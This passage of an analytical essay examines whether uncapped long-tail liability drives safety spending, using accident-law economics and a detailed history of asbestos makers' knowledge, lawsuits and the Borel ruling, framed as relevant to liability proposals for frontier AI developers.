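# Uncapped long-tail liability and safety spending: asbestos, tobacco, utility wildfires, and the implications for AI developers

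## How unlimited liability is meant to make firms safer

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to others. It is long-tail when payment comes due long after the conduct, as with a disease that takes decades to appear, or only if a rare and very costly event happens. It is uncapped when no statute limits the amount of damages. Asbestos manufacturers, cigarette makers and the California utility PG&E (Pacific Gas and Electric) all faced long-tail, uncapped liability for harm they could foresee. Whether this liability made them spend more on safety in advance matters for AI policy, because some proposals would rely on the same kind of liability to make frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, act more carefully.

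Such proposals rest on the economics of accident law. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the standard proof. If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm an accident causes, the total cost to society is x + p(x)h. More care lowers the probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less, so the total is smallest at the point, x*, where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm that has to pay h after every accident faces the same total cost, so it chooses x* out of self-interest, without an official having to tell it which precautions are worth buying.

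### Negligence, strict liability and caps

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused, whether or not it was careless. Negligence also requires proof that the defendant took less than reasonable care. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

In Shavell's simplest model, strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care. A firm under strict liability chooses x* because that minimizes its total cost. Under negligence, if the court sets the required level of care at x*, a firm is liable for the whole expected harm if it spends less than x* and owes nothing more if it spends x*. Outside that model the rules differ. A court applying negligence has to determine the right level of care and then observe the firm's actual level, so the standard leaves out precautions the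 court cannot see. A careful firm under negligence also never pays for accidents that happen despite its care, so it has no reason to cut back on a dangerous activity and will tend to do too much of it.

"Uncapped" describes the amount of damages and can go with either rule. *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2011) cites the US Oil Pollution Act as a capped rule, which in 2011 set a nominal limit of $75m for firms that had not committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A firm with such a limit ignores losses above it and so takes too little care. Removing the limit would fix this if firms could always pay.

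### The judgment-proof problem

Even when the law sets no cap on damages, a company can lose no more than it owns. If damages exceed that, it can file for bankruptcy, and the victims go without the rest. Its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. *Limited Liability* (Carney 1998) traces this protection for shareholders through several countries. Parliament granted it to registered English companies in 1855 and 1856. In the United States it was the general rule after 1830, with exceptions such as California, where shareholders answered for company debts in proportion to their holdings until 1931.

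Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages and so is indifferent to the part it cannot pay. The formal analysis goes back to Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He also describes an electricity company with $100m of assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Because the company can lose no more than $100m, it may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety. In his model of strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and care then rises with assets.

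Even a large firm can cause more harm than it can pay for. The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and imposed costs in the tens of billions of dollars. BP could pay, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser judge that damages on that scale would have bankrupted almost any other company, and that even large operators are judgment-proof for the most extreme accidents. They reject a low cap because it encourages excessive risk, and simple unlimited liability because it still lets firms with little to lose operate.

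Firms also partly control how much they can lose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi owners who borrowed heavily against their medallions, licences then worth about $275,000 each, so that lenders would be paid before accident victims. Owners of large fleets split them into companies holding two or three medallions each. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports similar efforts in shipping to limit liability under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Companies with a single ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The 1980 figure predates the Act by ten years, so the rise cannot show how much the Act contributed.

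Making shareholders pay the shortfall might not help much either. Carney doubts it would restrain a large public company, because its many scattered shareholders monitor managers poorly.

### What a precaution is worth to the firm

Limited assets are only one of the reasons why a firm may expect to pay less than the harm it causes. A rough formula puts the main ones together:

Private value of a precaution = Δp × q × min(H, A) × (1 − s) × d

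Here Δp is the fall in the probability of harm from the precaution, and q is the chance that the firm will have to pay if the harm happens. H is the harm and A is the firm's assets, so min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. s is the share that the firm shifts to customers, or to insurers who do not price risk. d is the discount for delay, since money due in thirty years is worth less today than money due tomorrow.

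In a hypothetical case, a precaution costs $300m a year and cuts the annual risk of a $100bn loss from 1% to 0.5%. The firm is certain to face a claim, so q is 1.

| Who bears the loss | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society, or a firm that pays for everything | 0.005 × $100bn | $500m |
| A firm with $20bn of assets | 0.005 × $20bn | $100m |
| The same firm, passing on 80% | $100m × 0.2 | $20m |
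| The same firm, also paying 30 years later, at 8% | $20m × 0.1 | about $2m |

The precaution costs $300m and is well worth it to society, but the firm would lose money on it even in the second row. Counting only its assets, the firm would need $60bn to break even. The legal rule in all four rows is strict liability without a cap.

The chance of paying, q, falls below 1 for many ordinary reasons. Victims may not be able to trace the source of the harm, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would bring in. Causation is especially hard to prove for diseases with several causes. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause, so a firm whose product accounts for 30% of the cases of a common cancer might never pay for any of them. In theory courts can correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/q, which Shavell notes restores the right incentive.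 But the correction fails if the multiplied sum exceeds what the firm owns.

A firm that passes its liability costs on to customers can still have an incentive to reduce risk. In a competitive market, the price of a product includes the maker's expected liability, so a firm that reduces its risk can charge less than its rivals. The incentive weakens where customers have no other supplier and a regulator lets the company charge them for the damages it has paid, an arrangement called cost recovery.

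In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful it is and set the premium to match (risk-priced insurance). If the insurer cannot observe this, the policy weakens the firm's incentive to take care. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200m that must by law carry a $1bn policy. If more frequent inspections and better training make no difference to the premium, the utility may skip them, whereas without the policy it would at least have its own $200m at stake. Firms that could owe more than they own are also reluctant to insure voluntarily. A person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

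### Where the formula is too simple

Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, which is a simplification. The third row of the table assumes that the firm shifts 80% of the $20bn it would otherwise have lost. If customers instead pay 80% of the full $100bn, the firm owes the remaining $20bn, which is all it has, and the precaution is still worth $100m to it. Delay also interacts with the other factors, because in thirty years the firm may have gone bankrupt for unrelated reasons or the legal deadline for claims may have passed. The table discounts the firm's payment but not the harm, which fits cases where people are harmed now and the firm pays later. If the harm is also thirty years away, its present value to society shrinks too. At a 3% discount rate the $500m becomes about $206m, and the precaution then costs more than it is worth to either the firm or society.

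*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) examines how q, the chance that a firm faces a claim, relates to A, its assets. Escaping some lawsuits reduces a firm's expected bill proportionally, while limited assets cap the bill at a fixed amount. The two have the same effect in the standard model, but only because precautions in that model reduce the probability of an accident and not its size. A precaution that instead cut the $100bn loss to $60bn, with the 1% risk unchanged, would be worth $400m a year to society. It would be worth $200m to a firm that always pays in full but faces a claim only half the time, and nothing to the firm with $20bn, which would lose everything either way. Limited assets therefore weaken the incentive to contain a catastrophe more than the incentive to prevent one.

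The economist Beard objected in 1990 that a judgment-proof firm might take as much care as is ideal, or even more. Money the firm spends on safety is money it would have lost anyway if an accident bankrupted it, so part of the cost of care falls on the victims. van ’t Veld and colleagues reply that a firm acting for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it exposed, so each dollar of care would cost the shareholders a full dollar. The dispute hardly matters for rare disasters, because with a remaining accident risk of 0.5%, Beard's effect reduces the real cost of the $300m precaution only to $298.5m.

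The formula also describes strict liability, and negligence can give firms a stronger incentive to take care. Under negligence, a firm that takes care is not liable at all, while under strict liability care only lowers its chance of being liable. If a court would regard the $300m precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes a 1% chance of losing the firm's assets. The precaution is then worth buying for any firm with more than $30bn in assets, half the $60bn needed under strict liability. Summers made this general point in 1983, and Shavell extended it to firms that dislike risk and can insure. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan think the result depends on ignoring a careless defendant's ability to escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In this example that is true of half the accidents, so the careless firm is liable only for the other half and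 the threshold returns to $60bn.

### Four ways to miss the target

In *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), Steven Garber distinguished four ways liability can fail. Givelber quotes the list in *Pure Smoke* (2005), an article on the tobacco companies' search for a safer cigarette. Underdeterrence means that liability doesn't bring about every safety improvement worth having, as in the lower rows of the table. Overdeterrence means that it brings about more safety than is worth its cost. Misdeterrence means that it leads to conduct that makes people less safe. "Absolute deterrence" means that it leads firms to abandon a worthwhile activity, and critics of American product liability have cited some childhood vaccines and small aircraft as examples.

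Misdeterrence is the hardest of these to square with the basic argument. Givelber gives the example of a guest who falls down a dark staircase. The next day, the owner installs a light. If the guest's lawyer could use the light to prove that the owner had been careless, owners might leave their stairs dark. American courts therefore exclude later repairs as proof of fault, but the rule has so many exceptions that owners can't rely on it. Even so, Givelber expects most owners to install the light, because the risk of liability for every future fall outweighs the risk of helping one past victim's case.

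That balance can reverse when a product has no obvious fix and its maker expects to be protected in court because customers knew of the danger. As long as no safer version exists, nobody can blame the maker for failing to sell one. Research might produce a safer version, or documents admitting the danger, and either would help people the product has already injured win their claims. In the formula, the research raises q on all past sales. If it raises the chance of having to pay $10bn of existing claims by five percentage points, it carries a hidden cost of $500m on top of the laboratory's budget. That cost rises with the potential liability.

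### What would count as evidence

Garber concluded that the American system was "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism" and that its effects differed substantially between industries. He warned that nobody can directly observe or measure some of the most important effects, including the innovation that liability discourages and the dangerous conduct it prevents. Spending is easier to observe. Safety investment is the money a firm spends, or the revenue it forgoes, to reduce harm through research, safer design, maintenance, warnings or shutdowns. It excludes spending on legal defence, even when liability causes that spending.

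The strongest evidence on deterrence is whether firms changed their safety investment before the disaster or before the first large judgments. Later spending is much weaker evidence, because by then regulators and lenders have changed their demands and the harm has made the danger obvious. Carney reports the objection that mass lawsuits commonly concern harm nobody could have foreseen, which no liability rule can deter. That objection has little force against a firm whose own staff had described the hazard years earlier.

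Low safety spending in advance does not by itself refute the theory. Shavell's model predicts that a firm in the bottom row of the table will refuse to spend $300m. The result would be stronger evidence against the theory if managers had expected to bear most of the cost and still had not spent. Testing the theory therefore requires evidence of the cost a firm expected to bear, as well as the damages the law allowed. Internal memoranda, financial reserves and insurance contracts are the most likely sources. A rise in spending is not enough to confirm the theory either, since a regulator's order or a competitor's safer product could have caused it.

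## Asbestos manufacturers before the large lawsuits, 1929 to 1973

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Manufacturers used it in pipe insulation, roofing, textiles and brake linings. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. These diseases appear long after exposure, a delay called latency. *Coping with Insidious Injuries*, Calhoun and Hiller's 1988 article on the American company Johns-Manville, puts the latency at 20 to 30 years for lung cancer and 20 to 40 for mesothelioma. Asbestosis generally develops over 10 to 30 years.

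Johns-Manville dominated many of its markets and was selling about $40m of goods a year by 1925. The second-largest producer was Raybestos-Manhattan, whose president was Sumner Simpson. Historians know a good deal about what the two companies' managers wrote to each other in the 1930s, because a lawyer for asbestos victims discovered Simpson's papers in 1977.

### What the companies knew

British factory inspectors described the "evil effects of asbestos dust" in their report for 1898. In *Report of Barry I. Castleman*, a history he wrote as an expert witness in an asbestos lawsuit, Castleman counts at least 60 publications on asbestosis by 1932. Four surveys in the 1930s each found the disease in at least a quarter of the factory workers they covered.

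| Published | Who carried out the survey | Workers with asbestosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1930, Britain | Merewether and Price, for the Factory Inspectorate | 26% of 363 workers, and 80% of those with 20 years or more in the industry |
| 1935, United States | Metropolitan Life, an insurance company | 53% of those with three years or more of exposure |
| 1935, Pennsylvania | The state's Department of Labor and Industry | about 25%, with cases at every level of dust measured |
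| 1938, North Carolina | The US Public Health Service | about 27.5% |

According to EBSCO's reference article *Confirmation of Asbestos Hazards Sparks Widespread Litigation*, Johns-Manville and several other producers commissioned Metropolitan Life's study in 1929 because they were concerned about liability, and Johns-Manville had the results in 1931. Its managers therefore knew the findings four years before the public did.

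An insurance actuary wrote in 1918 that American and Canadian companies did not sell life insurance to asbestos workers because they assumed the working conditions were unhealthy. The insurers would have had to pay for early deaths themselves, and they refused this business on much weaker evidence than the manufacturers had by 1935.

The danger to people who used asbestos products took longer to establish. Castleman dates the first published case to 1932, when a doctor from the US Bureau of Mines described a man who had maintained pipe insulation in a government hospital. More than 50 further reports on users had appeared by 1963, most covering only a few patients. Evidence on cancer also built up slowly, from the first case reports in 1935 to a 1942 textbook that called asbestos a probable cause of occupational cancer. The decisive study came in 1964, when Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount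 Sinai in New York, and his colleagues reported 45 lung cancer deaths in a group of insulation workers where they would have expected six or seven.

By the mid-1930s, a manufacturer could hardly doubt that its own factories were making workers ill. It could be less certain that its customers' workers were also becoming ill, but it had reason to investigate.

### The first lawsuits

Anna Pirskowski filed one of the earliest suits against Johns-Manville in 1929, in the federal court in New Jersey, according to a letter from the Law Offices of George W. Kilbourne (1980), which was suing the company at the time. By 1933 eleven former employees had asbestosis cases pending there. Minutes of a Johns-Manville board meeting that year, reproduced with the letter, record that the employees' attorney offered to settle all eleven for much less than the two sides had discussed before, and that the company's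 lawyers recommended paying about $30,000 on condition that the attorney promise in writing not to "directly or indirectly participate" in new actions against it.

The board authorized the president to negotiate on those terms. The minutes do not show the final payment, but the court dismissed all eleven cases in 1934, which is consistent with a settlement. A payment of $30,000 would have averaged about $2,700 per worker and totaled less than 0.1% of the company's 1925 sales.

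The condition may have been worth more to the company than the low price. The attorney had spent years on the first eleven cases and knew the medical evidence and the plant, and the next sick worker would have to find another lawyer. In the previous section's formula, Johns-Manville was paying to reduce q, the chance that it would have to pay for harm it had caused.

Suits continued in 1934, when employees from the company's plant at Waukegan, Illinois, filed about a dozen. Kilbourne thought their claims probably came to more than $1m. Claims are a poor guide to what plaintiffs receive, but the numbers worried industry in general. In January 1935 about 250 people from more than 50 industries met to discuss dust diseases and what was called at the meeting "the menace of ambulance chasing lawyers". Castleman reports that at this and later meetings lawyers set out a plan to limit lawsuits and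 compensation, partly by taking away the right to a trial. Makers of heat-resistant bricks did much of the organizing, so the plan was not the work of asbestos companies alone.

### Secrecy and company-funded research

In a 1935 letter to Simpson, Johns-Manville's general counsel, Vandiver Brown, wrote that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". Calhoun and Hiller found that executives repeatedly kept unfavourable research out of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine that producers and users read. The magazine had described the disease in March 1930, before this effort took hold.

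The following year Brown and Simpson proposed that the industry jointly fund medical research. Simpson wrote that once the companies had the findings, they could decide "whether we wish any publication or not". The resulting agreement with the Saranac Laboratories in New York State let the funders decide whether to publish the results, how much of them and in what form, and required Saranac to submit its manuscripts for approval.

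Much of this research was closer to legal defence than to safety investment. Brown and an outside lawyer said in 1934 that its purpose was to answer independent studies and resist compensation claims and lawsuits. In 1955 Saranac's director asked a trade association for money to study asbestos and cancer in animals, offering facts "to combat unjust compensation claims". The companies withheld results that did not serve these purposes. Some of what they published in the 1950s was misleading because it stressed that asbestosis did not cause cancer, which drew attention away from the evidence that asbestos did.

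Johns-Manville's doctors also did not tell workers when examinations showed signs of disease, and there is evidence that the company was still not warning employees about the dust as late as the 1960s.

Calhoun and Hiller conclude that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to withhold information. This is an example of misdeterrence, which Givelber also identified in tobacco research. Liability was probably not the asbestos companies' only motive, since publicity could also have driven away customers and workers. Fear of regulation can have a similar effect. Doctors advising the American Petroleum Institute had begun sending reviews of toxic substances to medical schools and health departments. In 1949, oil executives forbade them to do so without permission because they thought sharing the reviews might lead to government rules.

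### What the companies could expect to pay

Workers' compensation was the main limit on what a manufacturer could owe its own employees. Under these state schemes, injured workers receive benefits on a fixed scale without having to prove fault, and in return they generally lose the right to sue their employer. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, a foreman at a Massachusetts plant made the first official American claim for an asbestos disease in 1927. Some early statutes were unclear about occupational disease or, like New Jersey's, let workers choose between compensation and a lawsuit, which is why Johns-Manville's employees could sue it in 1929.

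Once a state's workers' compensation scheme covered dust diseases and excluded lawsuits, an employer's liability was capped and not large. In a 1969 talk on liability, Johns-Manville's general counsel, Herbert Morton Ball, left out claims by employees, explaining that compensation insurance generally covered them (Asbestos Cement Products Association, *Minutes of the First Annual Meeting of the Health & Safety Council/ACPA*, 1969).

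Charles Tomplait, a Texas insulation worker, for example, claimed compensation in December 1961 after about twenty years in the trade. The state board refused his claim a year later. He then sued for $14,035, the most the law allowed, and three insurance companies eventually settled for a total of $7,500.

A worker at another company could sue the manufacturer, because the manufacturer was not his employer. The law did not cap damages in these suits, but few people brought them. Many workers did not know that asbestos caused serious disease, and a worker who sued had to connect his illness with dust he had breathed decades earlier and identify whose products he had used. Tomplait sued eleven companies for $500,000 in December 1966, after changes in the law had made it easier to sue the maker of a dangerous product. Five eventually paid $15,000 each, for a total of ten times his compensation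 settlement, and a jury cleared Fibreboard, the only company that went to trial.

Insurance covered part of even this cost. Johns-Manville had liability insurance until 1976, when its insurers refused to renew because they could not estimate future claims well enough to set a price. Premiums in earlier decades probably did not track the hazard closely.

Whether preventing asbestosis saved a company money depended heavily on how many workers claimed. In a hypothetical factory with 1,000 workers, 260 would have asbestosis at the rate found in the British survey. If each received $2,700, as in the 1933 settlement, the company would owe about $700,000. If only eleven claimed, it would owe about $30,000, less than the cost of a $100,000 ventilation system that prevented every case. Delay would make the system look even less worthwhile financially, for the reasons given in the previous section.

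### *Borel v. Fibreboard*

Clarence Borel's case changed these expectations. Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He testified that he knew the dust was bad for him, but that he and the other insulators believed it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in January 1969. He sued eleven manufacturers that October and died before the trial.

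Four of the defendants settled before trial, and the judge dismissed the claim against a fifth. The jury found four of the remaining six negligent but also found that Borel himself had been careless. It held all six liable on a separate claim of strict liability and set damages at $79,436.24. The companies appealed to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which upheld the verdict in September 1973 in an opinion by Judge Wisdom (*Clarence Borel, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation et al*, 1973).

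He reasoned first that a dangerous product can be useful enough to be worth selling, but that the seller must warn users of any risk a reasonable person would want to know about before deciding whether to accept it. Without that warning, the law treats the product as defective because it is unreasonably dangerous. On this view, it did not matter whether the benefits of asbestos insulation exceeded its risks.

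The duty covered only dangers that the manufacturer knew of or could reasonably have foreseen. Wisdom acknowledged that this made strict liability for failure to warn "essentially similar" to negligence. But he set a demanding standard for what a manufacturer should foresee, requiring it to have the knowledge of an expert, keep up with the scientific literature and test its own products.

The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. Judge Wisdom rejected this, citing the medical literature of the 1930s and the testimony of the companies' own expert, who agreed that the danger of asbestosis had been common knowledge in that decade. None of the companies had tested the effect of its products on insulation workers. They also could not leave it to the contractors who bought the insulation to warn the men who installed it, because the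 warning had to be one that could reasonably be expected to reach the workers.

Causation was a harder problem because Borel had used products from all of the defendants, and no doctor could say which fibres had made him ill. Wisdom reasoned that because each exposure adds to the damage, the jury could find that every defendant had caused some of the injury. Two companies objected that Borel had not used their insulation until after 1962 and 1966 respectively, too late to have caused a disease that takes decades to develop. Wisdom replied that even recent exposure could have made Borel's condition worse.

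When several defendants have each contributed to a harm, Texas law divides the damages by requiring them to show how much each one caused. If they cannot, each is liable for the whole. This rule removed the advantage manufacturers had gained from workers handling many brands over a career. It also meant that a solvent company might have to pay the shares of companies that had gone out of business.

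Borel's own carelessness did not bar the strict liability claim. In the court's view, a person lost the right to recover only if he knew and understood the risk and unreasonably chose to take it.

The award was about 29 times the average in the 1933 settlement. Consumer prices roughly tripled between the two, so the real difference was closer to tenfold, and part of that reflects the usual gap between settlements and jury awards. More importantly, thousands of other insulation workers could now make the same argument with the same evidence. Calhoun and Hiller describe an avalanche of suits after the ruling, and Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

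### Safety spending before *Borel*

The documented safety measures were mostly inexpensive, and most date from the 1960s. In 1964, the year of Selikoff's study, Johns-Manville dropped its long-standing policy against health warnings on its asbestos products. That year Eagle-Picher, another manufacturer, told two of its customers that it was labelling the products it made for them. According to Castleman, neither customer then labelled the asbestos products it made itself.

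This is hard to reconcile with the evidence in *Borel* that no manufacturer warned insulation workers at any time during Borel's career, which lasted until 1969. The discrepancy may be partly because companies labelled only some products. Speaking to asbestos cement makers in 1969, Ball was still recommending that they put warnings on their packages.

Ball's talk shows what an industry lawyer expected, and what he thought companies should do, four years before the appeals court ruled. He described a recent case in which an insulation worker had sued ten manufacturers for $1m. He then listed others who might sue, including people who regularly sawed and nailed asbestos cement and families living near a plant. To reduce the risk, he advised warning labels, pamphlets on safe handling, controls on dust leaving the plants, and adequate research funding. He said the pamphlets might cause practical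 problems, but that the long-term legal protection outweighed the short-term disadvantages.

He also wanted the labels to avoid suggesting that the products were dangerous once installed, and he confined his discussion to asbestosis. He warned that every group he had listed might have a claim if it turned out that a single fibre could cause mesothelioma thirty years later.

The council's chairman, James Main, said the industry should tell customers how to handle the products safely because it had a moral responsibility to do so and because saying nothing might damage its position in court. The only council activity he priced was a subscription to an industrial health foundation, at $100 a year. He said that the industry had long taken steps to protect its factory workers from asbestosis, and members had toured Johns-Manville's plants to inspect the controls. Yet he was still urging companies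 to consider chest X-rays, up-to-date dust counts and engineering work on dusty jobs such as emptying bags of fibre, even though four surveys of the industry's workers had produced alarming results by 1938.

Substitutes did little to reduce asbestos use in this period. Fibreglass, graphite and a magnesia-based pipe insulation were available but did not perform as well. Asbestos remained a major ingredient in most of Johns-Manville's main products well after the lawsuits had begun, and its use fell quickly only in the 1980s.

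Some companies that only used asbestos seem to have been more careful than those that sold it. A retired Monsanto industrial hygienist testified that in the 1950s the chemical company provided showers and a daily change of clothes, including underwear, for employees who worked around asbestos insulation. He was recalling this some forty years later. If his account is right, these precautions were practical at the time, and a company could choose to take them even when it had little to fear from its employees' lawsuits.

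### The defence that companies followed the limits of the day

Manufacturers could point to dust limits recommended by official bodies. In 1938 the Public Health Service recommended a limit of 5 million particles per cubic foot of air. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, issued the same figure as a guideline in 1947 and did not lower it to 2 million until 1968. Manufacturers could also cite a 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards, which found just three cases of asbestosis and described the work as "a relatively safe operation".

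This defence has some merit, because few people expect a company to be stricter than its regulators. Public health officials and independent scientists supported the limit, and a manager in 1950 who kept a factory below it could honestly believe he was being careful.

Castleman replies that the limit had known weaknesses from the beginning. The Public Health Service called it tentative and noted that the Pennsylvania survey had found asbestosis at about that level of dust. The limit was also meant only to prevent asbestosis. In the 1950s, two American specialists pointed out that a limit set for some other disease could not be considered safe for a substance that also caused cancer, and both named asbestos. The committee that maintained the limits relied on unpaid volunteers, who rarely reviewed a substance again once it was on the list. The committee's 1966 account of the asbestos limit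 did not mention cancer.

The shipyard survey was weaker than its conclusion suggests. Wisdom noted that 95% of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, while asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years or more to show. The survey also warned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced considerably more disease. In the 1960s, Selikoff's team examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years in the trade.

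None of the manufacturers in *Borel* had ever measured whether insulation workers were breathing more dust than the guideline allowed, or told them that a guideline existed. This is the most damaging reply to the defence, and it does not depend on hindsight. The defence may excuse some of what happened inside the factories, but not exposures that the companies never checked.

### Britain's dust regulations

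In 1931, a year after Merewether and Price published their survey, Britain issued the Asbestos Industry Regulations, which required factories to use exhaust ventilation to remove dust from the main dusty processes. This duty applied immediately, whereas liability depended on a worker falling ill, discovering why and proving it in court twenty years later. American manufacturers had only a recommended limit, which some states adopted as a guideline, until the federal government set rules for its contractors and then a national workplace standard in 1972.

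It is harder to judge whether the British rules made factories much safer. Deaths in the 1930s and 1940s are weak evidence, since most of those workers had begun breathing the dust before 1931. The proper test would be to compare dust levels in similar British and American factories before and after that year. The regulations also concentrated on manufacturing, and ventilating a workroom does little for people outside it. In 1965 the British researchers Newhouse and Thompson reported that mesothelioma patients were far more likely than other patients to have worked with asbestos, shared a home with an asbestos worker or lived near a source of the dust.

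Some American evidence suggests that regulation changed companies' behavior when the risk of being sued had not. Westinghouse's medical director described the serious effects of asbestos in a 1947 book, but Castleman finds that the company did almost nothing to warn users of its products until federal regulations required it. In 1969 the asbestos cement makers opposed a bill in Congress on the safety of asbestos workers. They said it was badly drafted, which may have been true, but Main also wanted any future limits to be "workable" and companies to be able to contest penalties, apparently because he expected regulation to cost them money.

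### Did liability fail, or was there too little of it?

Most of the evidence on what the companies expected to pay suggests that they did not yet face liability large enough to fear. Workers' compensation limited what employees could recover, hardly any users sued before the late 1960s, and Johns-Manville's lawyers thought $30,000 was enough to dispose of eleven cases. The standard theory predicts that a firm in that position would spend little on safety. Another reading is that liability failed to deter Johns-Manville, because the company knew of the hazard, faced lawsuits with no statutory ceiling and still did not make its products safer, but this reading fits the evidence on expected payments less well.

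The second reading leaves out that managers helped keep the cost low by suppressing research and obtaining the attorney's promise. They may not have thought the potential bill was small. Brown's wish for minimum publicity makes most sense if he thought disclosure would be expensive, whether in lawsuits or in lost sales. The lawsuits of the 1930s did influence the companies' behaviour, but the companies put their effort into preventing claims, which was cheaper than preventing disease.

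Events in the 1960s fit this account. Industry lawyers began recommending warnings and research for explicitly legal reasons after independent doctors had published evidence that the companies could not control and users had started to sue. Selikoff's findings and union pressure also encouraged these measures, so liability cannot fully explain them, particularly the 1964 labels, which came before Tomplait sued the manufacturers. The response was also too late for a disease with such a long latency. Ball gave his advice in November 1969, a month after Borel had filed suit, and by then no warning could undo the exposure of insulation workers who had been breathing the dust since the 1930s.

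## What hazardous firms did once long-tail liability became real

After *Borel*, companies still doing hazardous work could make it safer. They could also shift liability to someone else or keep less money available to pay damages.

### Moving dangerous work into small companies

Ringleb and Wiggins argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990) that latency makes such arrangements more attractive. A company facing very large damages has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the decades between exposure and disease give it many ways to do so. The article focuses on vertical divestiture, in which a company stops doing the most dangerous stage of production and leaves it to a separate firm.

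Suppose a manufacturer with $1bn of assets runs a dusty process that will lead to $50m of claims in 25 years. If it keeps the process, it will probably still exist and be able to pay when the claims arrive. It could instead buy the finished part from a workshop with $1m of assets. The workshop's owners can take out the profits every year and close after a decade, before anyone is ill. Since they never expect to pay the $50m, they can leave it out of their price, and the manufacturer gets a cheaper part. The arrangement works less well for a risk such as an explosion, which would happen while the workshop was still open and its owners still had something to lose.

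If companies behave this way, small firms should multiply in hazardous industries when liability increases. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, so Ringleb and Wiggins studied the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, using a regression to adjust for other measured differences. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors. Che and Spier summarize the result as a 20% rise in the number of small corporations, which they attribute to large corporations outsourcing risky work.

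There are reasons to doubt that figure. The regression concerned the entry of small firms, some of which may have had no connection with a large company. The 1970s also brought federal workplace safety rules, including the 1972 asbestos standard. If inspectors visited small workshops less often than large factories, regulation alone would have pushed dangerous work toward small firms. Most sick workers could still claim only workers' compensation from their employers, so the fear of lawsuits would need to have had a very strong influence to explain so many new companies. A count of firms also doesn't show whether the small ones were more dangerous to work for. In a 2002 reprint, Ringleb and Wiggins cautiously concluded that divestiture "may be a significant problem".

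A related study, *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found that firms facing liability for their employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to outsource stages of production, and that small firms' production increased in those industries. This makes the outsourcing explanation more plausible, although Ringleb worked on both studies and hazardous industries may differ from safer ones in other ways.

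### When contracting out costs more

Hiring a contractor with little to lose can also create more liability than it avoids because, as *Liability and organizational choice* (Brooks, 2002) points out, such a contractor takes less care. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska increased oil companies' liability, they contracted out less.

A hypothetical oil company shows how this can happen. A spill would cost $1bn, and the annual risk with its own well-run ships is 1%, so it expects to pay $10m a year. A cheap contractor has a 3% risk, which triples the expected harm to $30m a year. If courts make the oil company pay for half of the contractor's spills, it expects to pay $15m a year. Leaving aside what the contractor charges, outsourcing saves the company money only if it would have to pay for fewer than one in three of the contractor's spills.

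Brooks's result contradicts the idea that more liability always leads to more outsourcing, but it is compatible with Ringleb and Wiggins's argument about latency. A large oil spill is immediate and usually easy to trace, so the company that hired the ship is an obvious one to sue, whereas a worker who falls ill thirty years after leaving a workshop may struggle to show who owned it. Some oil companies did try to distance themselves from liability for spills. Che and Spier mention the French company Elf Aquitaine, which decided after a spill in the Gulf of Mexico to give up ownership of its oil before it was shipped to American refineries.

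A company that moves dangerous work into a subsidiary may still be liable for the harm. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble*, explain that courts can make the parent pay if it gave the subsidiary too little money to cover foreseeable damages. Workers' compensation usually shields only the subsidiary, so its employees may be able to sue the parent for full damages. Selling a hazardous business doesn't remove the seller's liability for past exposure either. Hiring an independent contractor before exposure begins therefore protects a company better than using a subsidiary or selling the business late.

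### Buying unrelated businesses

Gormley and Matsa's own study is closer to an experiment. They examined what companies did when the US government added a chemical the companies used to its *Report on Carcinogens*, a regularly published list of substances that cause or probably cause cancer. Employers must warn workers about a listed chemical, but the listing itself does not restrict the chemical's use. A listing makes future claims more likely but barely changes a company's current income, because illness from exposure takes years to appear. Some workers who fall ill can sue for full damages despite the workers' compensation rules, for example if their employer also made the chemical or knew the risk and took few precautions.

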